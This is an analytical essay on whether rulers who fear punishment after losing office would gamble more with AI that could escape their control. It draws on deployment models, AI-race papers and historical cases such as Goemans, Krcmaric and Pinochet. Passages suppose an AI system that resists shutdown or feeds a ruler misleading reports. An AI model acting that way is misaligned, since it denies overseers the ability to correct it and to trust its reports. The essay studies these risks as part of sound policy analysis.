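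The danger is greatest when a leader is desperate and also faces a harsh fate if ousted. Suppose losing control of AI would kill everyone, which counts as a loss of 10. An autocrat facing the revolt, with an 80 per cent risk of ouster, would accept a 22 per cent chance of losing control. A democratic leader with the same risk of ouster would accept 4.6 per cent, because losing office would be much less bad for them.

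An elected leader also has fewer lawful ways to use AI to stay in power. If a system cut a prime minister's risk of losing office only from 25 to 24 per cent, the highest acceptable q would be 1.3 per cent. An autocrat can use the same technology to watch his opponents and replace disobedient officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, argues that AI-driven government promises more predictability and control than human bureaucracies, and that this would probably appeal particularly to states that put stability and control above other values.

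But AI might also make an autocrat easier to overthrow. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that automating the armed forces could make coups more likely, because insiders or hackers might take over the systems.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) claims more broadly that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, for two reasons. Neither punishment nor loyalty to the regime can influence autonomous AI agents, and automation could leave many citizens redundant and disaffected. The first reason suggests a higher q, because it concerns control of the AI itself. Only the second clearly raises the risk of ordinary ouster. That risk is more serious for governments that base their claim to rule on economic performance, although the same automation might also help them suppress protest.

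If AI does raise the risk of ouster, a harsh fate favours caution even when the system is perfectly obedient. Suppose the economic system raises the risk of ordinary ouster from 10 to 12 per cent. The autocrat would refuse it even if q were zero, because he would lose 0.1 from the extra danger and gain only 0.05 from the system. The democratic leader would still accept a q of up to about 2.5 per cent.

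### When the ruler does not know the odds

The model assumes that the ruler knows q, but nobody can currently estimate it to the nearest percentage point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says an AI system would need both the ability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it. Someone might also instruct a system to undermine control, and the report finds significant uncertainty about how common such motives are.

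Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for a state that races to build superintelligence. They base this on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, 38 to 51 per cent gave disasters on this scale at least a 10 per cent chance. The 15 per cent figure also applies to systems far more powerful than most that a ruler might deploy.

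Still, a ruler's beliefs matter a great deal in the model. An autocrat or democratic leader who put q at 15 per cent would refuse all three systems, and one who put it at 0.5 per cent would accept them all. A modest difference in how two leaders judge the technology could easily outweigh a large difference in their fates after office.

An autocrat may also get worse advice about q. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, argue that autocrats tend to lose wars partly because their generals expect severe punishment and so ignore what they know about whether a gamble is justified. AI engineers who fear punishment for delays might similarly keep quiet about a fault. The ruler's fear of losing power would not help if he thought a 10 per cent risk was only 2 per cent.

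### The option to wait

The ruler in the model must decide now, but in practice he could often test a system first, which usually favours caution. Suppose q is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent, and a year of tests would show which. The average of 5 per cent is just below the protective system's 5.3 per cent threshold, so a ruler who had to choose today would deploy it, but he would gain very little. He would gain about eight times as much by waiting and deploying only if q turned out to be 1 per cent. This comparison ignores the protection he would give up during the year and the chance that he would lose office before the tests ended.

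The option to wait makes secure rulers more careful but does little to restrain desperate ones. A party leader with a 5 per cent yearly risk of ouster can usually wait and still be in power to use the results, but a ruler with an 80 per cent chance of losing power within the year probably can't.

Competition also makes waiting less valuable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) starts from the standard theory of irreversible investment, in which uncertainty is a reason to delay. But if the first to deploy gains a large advantage, each competitor fears that the other will deploy while it waits.

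### Attitudes to risk

The model treats rulers as risk-neutral, multiplying each loss by its probability. People who expect a loss often take chances they would refuse in a better position, so a threatened ruler might gamble more than the model implies.

The threat could also make him more wary of anything unfamiliar. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) find it plausible that civil wars and other conflicts not between great powers would lead to the deployment of poorly controlled AI, because delay is harmful in war. But they also suggest that people at war might prefer slower deployment of reliable systems, since an error could be disastrous. They describe their work on loss of control as speculative, and it depends on the assumptions that those in charge fear losing the war more than losing control of the AI and that safer systems perform worse.

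The second assumption also matters for rulers in peacetime. If an obedient system protected a ruler just as well as an unreliable one did, he would have no reason to risk using the unreliable one.

### Pressure from rival states

A ruler who refuses an AI system may be in more danger if a rival state builds one. In the model, this raises h for anyone who abstains.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and its leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. They also see a 20 per cent chance that China will develop it if the United States does not, which would lead either to a loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If they consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. In the model's terms, h is 20 per cent, h′ is zero and C equals F, so they would accept any q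 below 20 per cent.

The result depends on treating defeat by China as no better than losing control of a superintelligence. If defeat were half as bad, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent and American leaders would be indifferent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its race model but describes the assumption as probably unrealistic, because states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

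Rivalry probably affects autocrats and democratic leaders similarly. A prime minister can expect a safe retirement after losing an election, but perhaps not after losing to a foreign power. Most leaders deposed by other states went into exile or to prison. If elected leaders could expect similar treatment, foreign conquest would leave them not much better off than autocrats, which would weaken the argument from personal exposure because it depends on autocrats facing worse fates.

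#### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

Tan concludes that if a catastrophe in such a race would harm both competitors equally, whoever caused it, the harm appears on both sides of each competitor's decision and cancels out. A larger catastrophe therefore does not deter either of them, and it even widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing.

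A small change to the ruler's decision shows why. Suppose a rival will certainly deploy a system with the same q, a loss of control would hurt everyone equally, and a second system would add no further risk. The ruler then faces the danger whether he deploys or not. The rule becomes

B + (1 − q)(V + F)(h − h′) > 0

C has disappeared. He should deploy anything that lowers his risk of ordinary ouster, even if a catastrophe is likely.

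A punishment that falls only on the ruler who deployed the system does not cancel out. Tan proposes private liability, a penalty on whoever deploys unsafe AI, as one remedy for the race. A ruler's fear of what his successors would do to him works in much the same way. So an autocrat in a race could still be deterred by an AI failure that would topple his own government but not his rival's. His fear of punishment gives him no reason to hold back if the catastrophe would destroy both governments.

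#### When a rival might also hold back

Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the effect of a larger catastrophe. In their model, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the benefit of winning, both do best to pause. If the harm is smaller, both may race, or the state that is ahead may pause while the other tries to overtake it. In a middle range, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

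The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating, so restraint by one side would not prevent the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues allow both sides to stop, which would prevent it.

Katzke and Futerman also think that mutual restraint is possible. They describe the race as a trust dilemma in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. The numbers are only illustrative, but restraint doesn't always require much trust if racing is dangerous enough.

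Winning the AI race may also be worth less than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a state can dominate its rivals through AI only if it keeps control of the AI. They argue that states should therefore value winning less, because rapid progress that put one state far ahead would also make control harder to keep.

Leaders' beliefs about their rivals are therefore crucial. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but warn that it might start if it came to believe the United States was. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a grave danger, which would make a pause more likely. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and American opinion polls, so it is weak evidence of what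 an autocrat thinks.

When several governments can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone, even if most rulers are cautious. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If five governments each had an independent 10 per cent chance of deploying a disastrous system, the chance that at least one did so would be about 41 per cent. Fear of a harsh fate after ouster could therefore make the average autocrat more careful and still leave the world in greater danger, if it also made one desperate ruler more willing to gamble.

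## What leaders who feared punishment did in war and when leaving power

Leaders who feared punishment have often kept fighting or stayed in power when they could have settled or left. They did so mainly when giving way looked at least as dangerous to them as carrying on. Rulers who could survive a modest defeat had good reason to accept one. This history is therefore evidence against the premise that fear makes threatened rulers more cautious, but it is weaker evidence about secure ones.

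### Germany and Russia in the First World War

In November 1914 the German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, told the chancellor that Germany could not win a decent peace while Britain, France and Russia remained allied, but Germany fought for four more years.

In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) explains such decisions by what a leader can expect after losing a war. He compares modest and disastrous defeats, after which a leader may stay in power, lose it, or lose it and also be exiled, imprisoned or killed. A dictator can often stay in power after a modest defeat by repressing his opponents. A democratic leader will probably lose office but will seldom be punished further. Mixed regimes allow some competition for power but exclude much of the population. Their leaders are likely to lose office and be punished further whether the defeat is modest or disastrous. Goemans puts the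 Kaiser's Germany and the Tsar's Russia in this group.

For example, suppose that on the severity scale from 0 to 100, a dictator faces 0 after a modest defeat and 80 after a disaster, while the leader of a mixed regime faces 80 after either. Each can accept a modest defeat now or fight on, with a 20 per cent chance of victory and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Fighting on has an expected severity of 64 for both. The dictator should settle, since that reduces the severity to 0, but the leader of the mixed regime should fight, since settling would bring 80. A democratic leader who faces 10 after any defeat would gain only 2 points by fighting on, and the losses from continuing the war would easily outweigh that.

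The statistics fit this account. Goemans found that wars with a losing mixed regime lasted longer than other wars and caused more battle deaths on both sides.

Goemans's book *War and Punishment* follows Germany, Russia, Britain and France through the First World War. How each government changed its demands as its prospects changed is better evidence than how long it fought, because Britain and France also fought to the end. He argues that German leaders raised their war aims as victory became less likely, because they thought only a peace with large gains would keep the public from turning on them.

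They also took bigger risks. In January 1917 they decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning, although they knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. The naval staff promised to force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American troops could affect the outcome. The United States declared war in April, and Britain did not give in.

The two monarchs had reason to worry. Kaiser Wilhelm II fled to the Netherlands in November 1918 and never returned. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated in March 1917, and the Bolsheviks shot him and his family the next year. Their fates don't prove that they acted out of fear for themselves, since both also had allies to consider and had already lost huge numbers of men. But Nicholas had behaved differently in 1905, when Russia accepted a losing peace with Japan. He kept his throne, although a revolution forced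 him to promise an elected parliament weeks later. That fits Goemans's theory, because Russia was still an outright autocracy when it made peace.

In this theory, dictators cut their losses and the leaders in the middle gamble. By analogy, a dictator who could survive the embarrassment of a failing AI system would have good reason to switch it off early, while a ruler who expected to fall as soon as he admitted the failure would have a reason to leave it running.

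### Amin's invasion of Tanzania

Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, and by 1978 parts of his army were in revolt. That October, Ugandan troops invaded north-western Tanzania, and Amin soon announced that he had annexed the land up to the Kagera River. Tanzania counter-attacked. Its army and a force of Ugandan exiles captured Kampala in April 1979, and Amin fled.

Historians disagree about whether Amin planned the invasion to strengthen his position or had already lost control of his army and simply approved the invasion after his soldiers crossed the border. If he planned it, it looks like a gamble by an insecure ruler. A short, successful war might have united the army, and would at least have kept restless units away from the capital.

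It is also doubtful that fear of a harsh fate explains the decision. Amin knew that an ousted president could find refuge, since Milton Obote, whom he had overthrown, was living in Tanzania. Amin himself later lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until he died in 2003. His case is evidence that rulers take risks when they are likely to lose power, but weaker evidence that they take bigger risks when they expect worse punishment.

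### The risk of forcible removal

A general test needs an estimate of how much danger each leader was in. Chiozza and Goemans (2011), in *Leaders and International Conflict*, estimate the risks of regular and forcible removal separately. Their statistical model treats the two as clocks, either of which can end a leader's time in office. On each clock, the risk at a given moment is:

risk = baseline risk × country multiplier × effect of the leader's circumstances

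The baseline risk can change with time in office. The country multiplier averages 1 and accounts for factors the researchers could not measure. In a country with a multiplier of 1.5, leaders face a risk 50 per cent higher than expected from their circumstances. Those circumstances include whether the leader started, inherited or was the target of a conflict, and whether he won, lost or drew.

Chiozza and Goemans found, in data covering more than eighty years, that leaders at high risk of forcible removal start more conflicts, which suggests that fear does not favour caution. Leaders who expect a regular removal tend to avoid conflict because they have little to gain from it and much to lose.

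The result depends on treating the two ways of losing office separately. An earlier study by the same researchers looked at the overall risk of losing office and found the opposite, that leaders at greater risk were less likely to start an international crisis. A prime minister who is behind in the polls and a general who hears rumours of a coup may be equally likely to lose office within the year, but they seem to respond differently.

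The model also assumes that the risks of forcible and regular exit are independent. This is questionable because a ruler who hears of a coup plot may resign first, turning a forcible exit into a regular one. Chiozza and Goemans ran two kinds of test for this problem. They report that the second kind found it in only "a handful" of cases, but their printed results show it in 25 of 64. Those 25 include every test on democracies and on rich countries, where forcible removals are rare and the estimates are probably unstable. The model for all leaders passed, so the main finding is more reliable than the estimates for particular groups of countries.

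No model could fully separate a ruler's fear of punishment from his wish to stay in office. A ruler who expects a coup might start a war to send dangerous officers to the front, even if his successors had promised him a pension.

### Why a harsher fate makes a leader concede less

Debs and Goemans, whose figures on leaders' fates appear earlier, built a bargaining model that combines the two motives. Suppose two states dispute a province. War destroys lives and money, so there is normally some division of the province that both sides would prefer to fighting. But each leader also considers how a concession would affect his hold on office. The more it would weaken that hold, and the more he would lose along with office, the less he is willing to concede. If the shares the two leaders need add up to more than the whole province, no division satisfies both, and they fight.

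The invented values from the model of AI deployment can illustrate this. Office is worth 1 to both leaders, and ouster costs the autocrat a further 4 and the democratic leader a further 0.2. Suppose that conceding the province costs either leader 0.1 directly and adds 10 percentage points to his chance of ouster, while fighting costs 0.3 directly. The total costs are then:

| Leader | Conceding | Fighting, if war adds 4 points to the risk of ouster | Fighting, if war adds 15 points |
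|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Democratic leader | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The autocrat fights if war is safer for him than conceding. If war is more dangerous, he concedes, and he has a stronger reason to do so than the democratic leader, who concedes in both cases. The pattern is the same in the model of AI deployment.

Debs and Goemans tested the theory by comparing autocracies with each other. Civilian dictators fare better after losing office than military rulers and monarchs do, so under the theory they should be more willing to make concessions. They were the least likely of the three to be involved in war. Because the comparison leaves out democracies, free elections and a free press can't explain the difference. But a ruler can be involved in a war because a neighbour invaded, without having gambled on anything.

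China's leader is a civilian who heads a party. On this evidence, he belongs to the group of autocrats with the least reason to choose a dangerous course over a concession.

### Why some rulers flee and others fight to the end

A ruler who is losing may want to leave, but he has little reason to trust his opponents' promises to leave him alone, because nothing forces them to keep those promises once he gives up power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014) explains that exile used to solve it, because a ruler living in a third country was out of his enemies' reach.

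That became less reliable in October 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in London. No foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes before. A few months earlier, governments had agreed to create the International Criminal Court.

Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, compared leaders who had presided over atrocities with leaders who had not. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate, but since then the culpable leaders have been about six times less likely to flee abroad. OpenGlobalRights' summary of the research, *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, contrasts Amin, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti, who retired abroad, with Muammar Gaddafi, Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast and Assad, who clung to power.

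Several states offered Gaddafi refuge as rebels advanced in 2011. He refused and fought until rebels killed him that October. He had reason to doubt the offers, because Nigeria had given refuge to Charles Taylor of Liberia in 2003 and then gave him up three years later. An international court eventually sentenced Taylor to 50 years in prison.

Pinochet's arrest provides the best available evidence on how the severity of punishment itself affects leaders, because it worsened the prospects of one group much more than those of another without changing how any of them governed. Comparisons between regimes mix a leader's likely fate with everything else about his country. Krcmaric's early draft also reports that civil wars lasted longer under culpable leaders after 1998, but not before.

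Krcmaric's argument faces objections. A formal model by the political scientist Michael Gilligan implies that the International Criminal Court should not prolong any dictator's rule. In the model, some rulers who are about to fall would surrender to the court, so other states can safely refuse them asylum. Krcmaric replies that no head of state had done this when he wrote, and that the model assumes states face no consequences for sheltering a wanted man. Kubota and colleagues found that later exiles had no better human rights records than earlier ones. This is harder to answer, because Krcmaric's argument predicts that later exiles would have better records.

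Assad fought for thirteen years, which fits Krcmaric's argument, but he fled to Moscow when rebels reached Damascus. Sheikh Hasina fled to India the same year. Neither Russia nor India belongs to the International Criminal Court. Safe exile seems to be rarer than it was but still possible, at least for rulers with a powerful ally outside the court's reach.

The threat of prosecution can also restrain leaders. If committing atrocities would rule out exile, a leader who might need it one day has a reason not to commit them. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, describes a justice dilemma in which the same threat deters atrocities beforehand but prolongs wars once leaders have committed them. His book, *The Justice Dilemma*, also argues that international justice has both effects.

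The prospect of punishment could affect how a ruler handles AI in the same way. It gives him a reason to test a system carefully before he deploys it, but also a reason to hide the damage and hold on to power once the system has done serious harm.

### Constitutions that protect outgoing dictators

A ruler who can't safely go abroad may try to make it safe to stay at home. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo 2014) studied outgoing dictators in countries that became democratic between 1875 and 2004. Those whose constitutions stayed in force under the new democracy were considerably less likely to face severe punishment.

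Such constitutions protect the old rulers by letting them keep some influence. When Chile became a democracy in 1990, Pinochet's constitution gave members of the old elite Senate seats for life, tilted the electoral system in their favour and let the army choose its own commander. South Africa's 1993 constitution guaranteed the white-led National Party a place in government until 1999 and protected the jobs of soldiers, police officers and civil servants.

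Albertus and Menaldo suggest that new democracies keep these rules partly because opponents struggle to assemble a coalition large enough to change them. The army can also see from the text exactly which acts it should resist, and a government that ignored one article would cast doubt on the rest. The old elite can also use its advantages to gain new ones, for example by redrawing electoral districts.

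These arrangements are common. Albertus and Menaldo later found that 66 per cent of new democracies inherited a constitution from a dictatorship, according to Daily Maverick.

It is less clear that the constitution itself protects dictators. A dictator strong enough to impose one may be strong enough to avoid prison without it. Albertus and Menaldo try to address this by using the state's capacity and the strength of its legislature to predict which dictators could impose constitutions. But a capable state with a strong legislature may also be more law-abiding, and so less likely to take revenge. Their list of dictators is also broader than the word suggests. The earliest is William Gladstone, who left office as British prime minister in 1885, and few people would attribute his safety to a bargain with his successors.

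Pinochet's case shows the limits of such protection. British police arrested him while he was a senator for life, and Chilean courts removed his immunity after he returned home in 2000. He died in 2006 without a conviction.

### Whether a safer exit makes leaders less reckless

Safe exile did not stop Amin from invading Tanzania, but it probably helped to end the war once he was losing. Krcmaric's evidence also concerns rulers who are already in trouble, and suggests that they fight longer if they have nowhere to go. There is less evidence that a safe retirement makes rulers more careful before trouble starts, and it comes mainly from the peacefulness of civilian dictators.

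For AI, a lot depends on what the guarantee covers. In the model of AI deployment, a guarantee can reduce the cost of ouster from 4 to 0.2 in every case, or only if the ruler does not lose control of an AI system. These are the highest chances of losing control that the autocrat would then accept:

| System | No guarantee | Safe whatever happens | Safe unless he loses control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
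| Helps the economy | 1.1% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Protects the leader | 5.3% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Protects the leader, but could kill everyone | 2.3% | 0.55% | 0.55% |

An unconditional guarantee makes him more willing to use the economic system, because he no longer has much to fear if it fails, and less willing to risk killing everyone, because he needs the protection less. The conditional guarantee makes him more careful with all three systems, and much more careful with the two that protect him.

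The conditional guarantee has the drawback that Krcmaric describes. If the system fails, the guarantee lapses, and the ruler is in Gaddafi's position. The ruler would also have to believe the promise. A party whose retired leaders live in peace can cite that record as evidence, but a personalist ruler's opponents usually have no such record.

### Reasons to doubt the link between fear and war

Research gives only weak support to the idea that unpopular leaders start wars to distract the public. As noted above, leaders in greater danger of losing office start fewer crises. Studies have also found that being the target of a crisis has no discernible effect on whether a leader keeps office, which suggests that the public does not reliably rally behind a leader under threat. A leader who understood this would see little point in starting a war to win public support. The argument that leaders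 gamble on war is based mostly on those who fear a coup or revolt, for whom the army's loyalty matters more than public opinion.

Leaders and their enemies also choose which conflicts to enter. Insecure leaders are less likely to become targets in a crisis, perhaps because other governments expect them to fight hard. Some rulers who wanted a war may not have found a suitable one. Others started wars they had good reason to expect to win, and those wars shouldn't count as desperate gambles.

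A third difficulty is that the same trait of a regime can lead both to war and to harsh fates for its leaders. Generals may fight more often because they have spent their careers learning to use force, and they may suffer worse fates because their rivals are armed too. This could explain Debs and Goemans's result without any fear of punishment. In that case, making a general's retirement safer would not make him more peaceful.

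Comparing individual leaders avoids part of this problem. Prorok studied a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, and asked whether each leader was culpable for the war. Culpability varies between leaders of the same country, so the type of regime can't easily explain its effects. Culpable government and rebel leaders were less likely than other leaders to end the war or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to end in an extreme outcome. They were also more likely to be punished after performing badly.

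The theory of gambling predicts this, but conviction could also explain some of it. A leader who started a war presumably thought it was worth fighting, while a successor may never have agreed. Croco also expects culpable leaders to fight their wars differently, because they risk punishment at home. Fear of punishment and conviction probably both matter, and they would reinforce each other in a ruler who had personally championed an AI system.

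### How far war resembles deploying AI

The closest parallel is between continuing a losing war and refusing to shut down a failing AI system, because stopping either would mean admitting a mistake. The evidence from Goemans, Krcmaric and Prorok is directly relevant here. Starting a war is a looser parallel to deploying a system, as most deployments happen in peacetime under rulers in no immediate danger.

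War also has a visible enemy. Falkenhayn could tell by November 1914 that his offensive had failed, because the front had stopped moving. An AI system that gave a ruler misleading reports might show no such sign. A losing leader can also usually end a war on some terms, because an enemy government can accept a surrender, but an AI system that resisted shutdown might not offer any terms.

Rulers know much more about the possible outcomes of war than about those of losing control of AI. They have centuries of defeats to learn from, and they know that the worst result for them personally is to lose office and be killed by their enemies. No ruler has lost office because an AI system escaped control, so there is no record to show how likely that is or what would follow. That uncertainty might frighten a ruler more than a war would, but he might also ignore a danger that has never harmed another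 ruler.

Leaders may in some respects be more tempted to gamble with AI than their record in war suggests. A war needs an opponent, a mobilised army and usually a public justification. A ruler can buy an AI system quietly and extend its powers one step at a time, without ever making a decision as alarming as an invasion. His officers might object to a reckless war but never learn what the AI system can do.

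In another respect, the historical record probably overstates how willing such leaders would be to risk losing control of AI. A desperate ruler can't choose a war that he is sure to win, but he may be able to buy a less capable AI system that reliably obeys him.

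## How rulers have treated technology that could unseat them

Rulers have blocked useful technology when they thought it would help their enemies, and bought it eagerly when they thought it would keep them in power. An autocrat can therefore be wary of a technology for selfish reasons, but only if he notices the danger. The rulers with the most to fear are often badly informed. The Chinese, British and American governments have all heard warnings about losing control of AI, but none of their public statements shows that a leader fears for his own safety.

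### Why a ruler might block a useful technology

New technology usually makes a country richer, which gives its ruler more to tax and makes him more popular. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that some rulers have opposed it anyway because it can also make them easier to replace, which the paper calls the political replacement effect.

A technology may enrich a rival group, as industrialisation enriched factory owners, who then used their money to gain power. It may also leave the ruler unsure where his enemies are. Suppose he has 12 regiments and knows which four of his ten regions are rebellious. He can send three regiments to each of the four. If the chance of a successful revolt is then 2 per cent in each, his total risk is about 8 per cent. If new industries change which four regions are dangerous and he can't tell which, he has to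 spread his regiments over all ten. If the chance in each dangerous region rises to 5 per cent, his total risk is about 19 per cent.

A promise to compensate him for losing power would not reassure him, because of the commitment problem described earlier.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler who blocks a technology risks being replaced by someone who will adopt it. A ruler who adopts it loses some of his advantage over challengers. He compares his income in each case, multiplied by his chance of keeping power. The figures below use their formula with invented values, in which the technology raises output by 10 per cent and removes two-thirds of the ruler's advantage:

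| Ruler | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he blocks | Expected income if he adopts | Expected income if he blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces strong competition | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Partly secure | 60% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Fully entrenched | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Rulers block politically disruptive technology only when their hold on power is partly secure. Entrenched rulers have nothing to fear from it, and those who face strong competition could lose power if they disappointed people by blocking it.

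A foreign threat can lead the partly secure ruler to adopt technology he would otherwise block. If his country has a 50 per cent chance of escaping invasion without the technology and a 55 per cent chance with it, his expected income is 0.363 if he adopts it and 0.35 if he blocks it.

A ruler who loses power in this model gets nothing, but nobody exiles, jails or kills him. Adding a punishment has the same effect as in the earlier model of AI deployment. If removal also lowered the ruler's payoff by 4, the partly secure ruler's preference for blocking would grow from 0.04 to 0.44. For the ruler facing strong competition, the preference for adopting would grow from 0.15 to 0.55.

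### Railways in Russia and Austria

Acemoglu and Robinson's clearest examples of rulers blocking new technology come from two nineteenth-century monarchies. Nicholas I became tsar of Russia in 1825 during a revolt by army officers. According to historians they cite, his government held back economic development because it feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would help them move around. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Austria opened its first steam railway in 1837, two years after he died.

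Both men had family reasons to fear losing power. Officers had murdered Nicholas's father, Tsar Paul, in 1801, and French revolutionaries had guillotined Francis's aunt, Marie Antoinette, in 1793. It is plausible that they were thinking of their own safety when they considered railways, though this history doesn't prove it.

Foreign threats changed policy in Russia and Japan. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Alexander II began a large railway-building programme and freed the serfs. Japan's shoguns had banned almost all overseas trade before an American fleet arrived in 1853. The government that replaced them industrialised the country quickly, but left much of the new industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the state.

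Nicholas's fears also turned out to be reasonable. Industrialisation created a working class in Russia's cities, and revolution followed in 1905.

Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of this history "necessarily speculative". They have no independent measure of how secure each ruler was, so they risk judging a ruler's security by whether he blocked technology. For example, they attribute the British aristocracy's tolerance of industry to its secure position, but a tsar who appointed every minister could also look secure.

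The Russian case is also less clear than they suggest. They repeat a claim that Russia built only one railway under Nicholas, but it opened a short line outside St Petersburg in 1837 and a much longer one from the city to Moscow in 1851. Nicholas may have feared what workers would do with railways, but he approved the Moscow line against the advice of most of his ministers, partly because it could move troops quickly.

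### Facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies facial recognition, which directly helps a government control its people. It tests whether police in Chinese prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, bought more of the technology after local unrest. The study combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of about three million government purchases.

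When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both. To rule this out, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. When they counted only the unrest predicted by the weather and unrest elsewhere, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers the following year and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

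Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets produced less extra unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. For facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras, they say the effect fell by half, although their printed estimates imply about 60 per cent. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that policing was responsible, and not just better local government.

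The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The data also come from news reports, so if police forces with better AI were better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would appear to fall more than it did. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less politically sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes this bias less likely.

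The main analysis leaves out contracts with the central and provincial governments, so the buyers it covers were local police forces. A police chief who buys cameras after a riot may be worried about his next promotion, so his decision is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping fears.

The purchases also helped the AI industry. Two years after winning a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for commercial customers. A government that buys AI only to control its people may therefore speed up the development of AI that is harder to control.

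### Strengthening or weakening the ruler

Nicholas's fear of railways and the Chinese police's enthusiasm for facial recognition are consistent if rulers judge a technology by whether it makes them more or less likely to lose power. The same ruler could refuse railways and buy facial recognition without any change in his willingness to take risks. In the earlier model of AI deployment, railways raise the risk of ordinary ouster and facial recognition lowers it.

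Trains and police cameras are unlikely to escape their operators' control. Francis was afraid of what people would do with trains, and police can switch off their cameras. These cases show that rulers care about a technology's political effects, but they are only indirect evidence of how rulers would treat an AI system that might not obey them.

Advanced AI is also harder to classify than a railway or a camera. A single model might help the police search their files, put thousands of clerks out of work and help dissidents write leaflets. A ruler could try to get the benefits without the dangers by letting his officials use it freely and restricting the public's use.

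A closer precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s for ordering a nuclear counterattack if an enemy had killed the leadership. Its designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union adopted one that left the final decision to officers in a bunker. It seems to have rejected the automatic version because nobody could have stopped it. This doesn't show that autocrats are more careful because they face worse fates after losing office, since an accidental nuclear war would have been a disaster for everyone, and the United States also kept humans in charge of launching its missiles.

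### Why a ruler may not see the danger

Francis could easily imagine a revolution, because one had killed his aunt. A fault in an AI system is much harder for a ruler to see, and he has to rely on others to tell him about it.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that autocrats get poor feedback on their policies because critics risk punishment. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting disease. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials didn't use the system, and they punished a doctor who raised the alarm. They kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over.

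A few cautious officials can keep a ruler ignorant. If a warning about a fault in an AI system has to pass through four people, and each has a 70 per cent chance of passing it on, it will reach the ruler only about 24 per cent of the time. If journalists or outside inspectors also have a 50 per cent chance of discovering the fault and publishing it, his chance of hearing about it rises to 62 per cent.

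Bad news can fail to reach the people who need it in democracies too. The main difference between the *Challenger* and Chernobyl accidents of 1986 was how quickly each country admitted what had gone wrong. In January, engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, but the senior officials who approved the launch never heard the warning. The shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven, and a presidential commission published the story within five months. Soviet engineers had discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods in Chernobyl's type of reactor could briefly raise its power, but the operators did not know this when they pressed the emergency shutdown button that April. Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators, and international experts did not revise that account until 1992.

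Farrell and colleagues think that an autocrat who uses AI to get better information than his officials give him could make worse mistakes, because his own beliefs shape what the system measures and how people interpret the results. A system trained on arrest records, for example, will flag the people whom the police already suspect. If censors delete complaints about a policy, a system trained on what remains may overestimate the policy's popularity.

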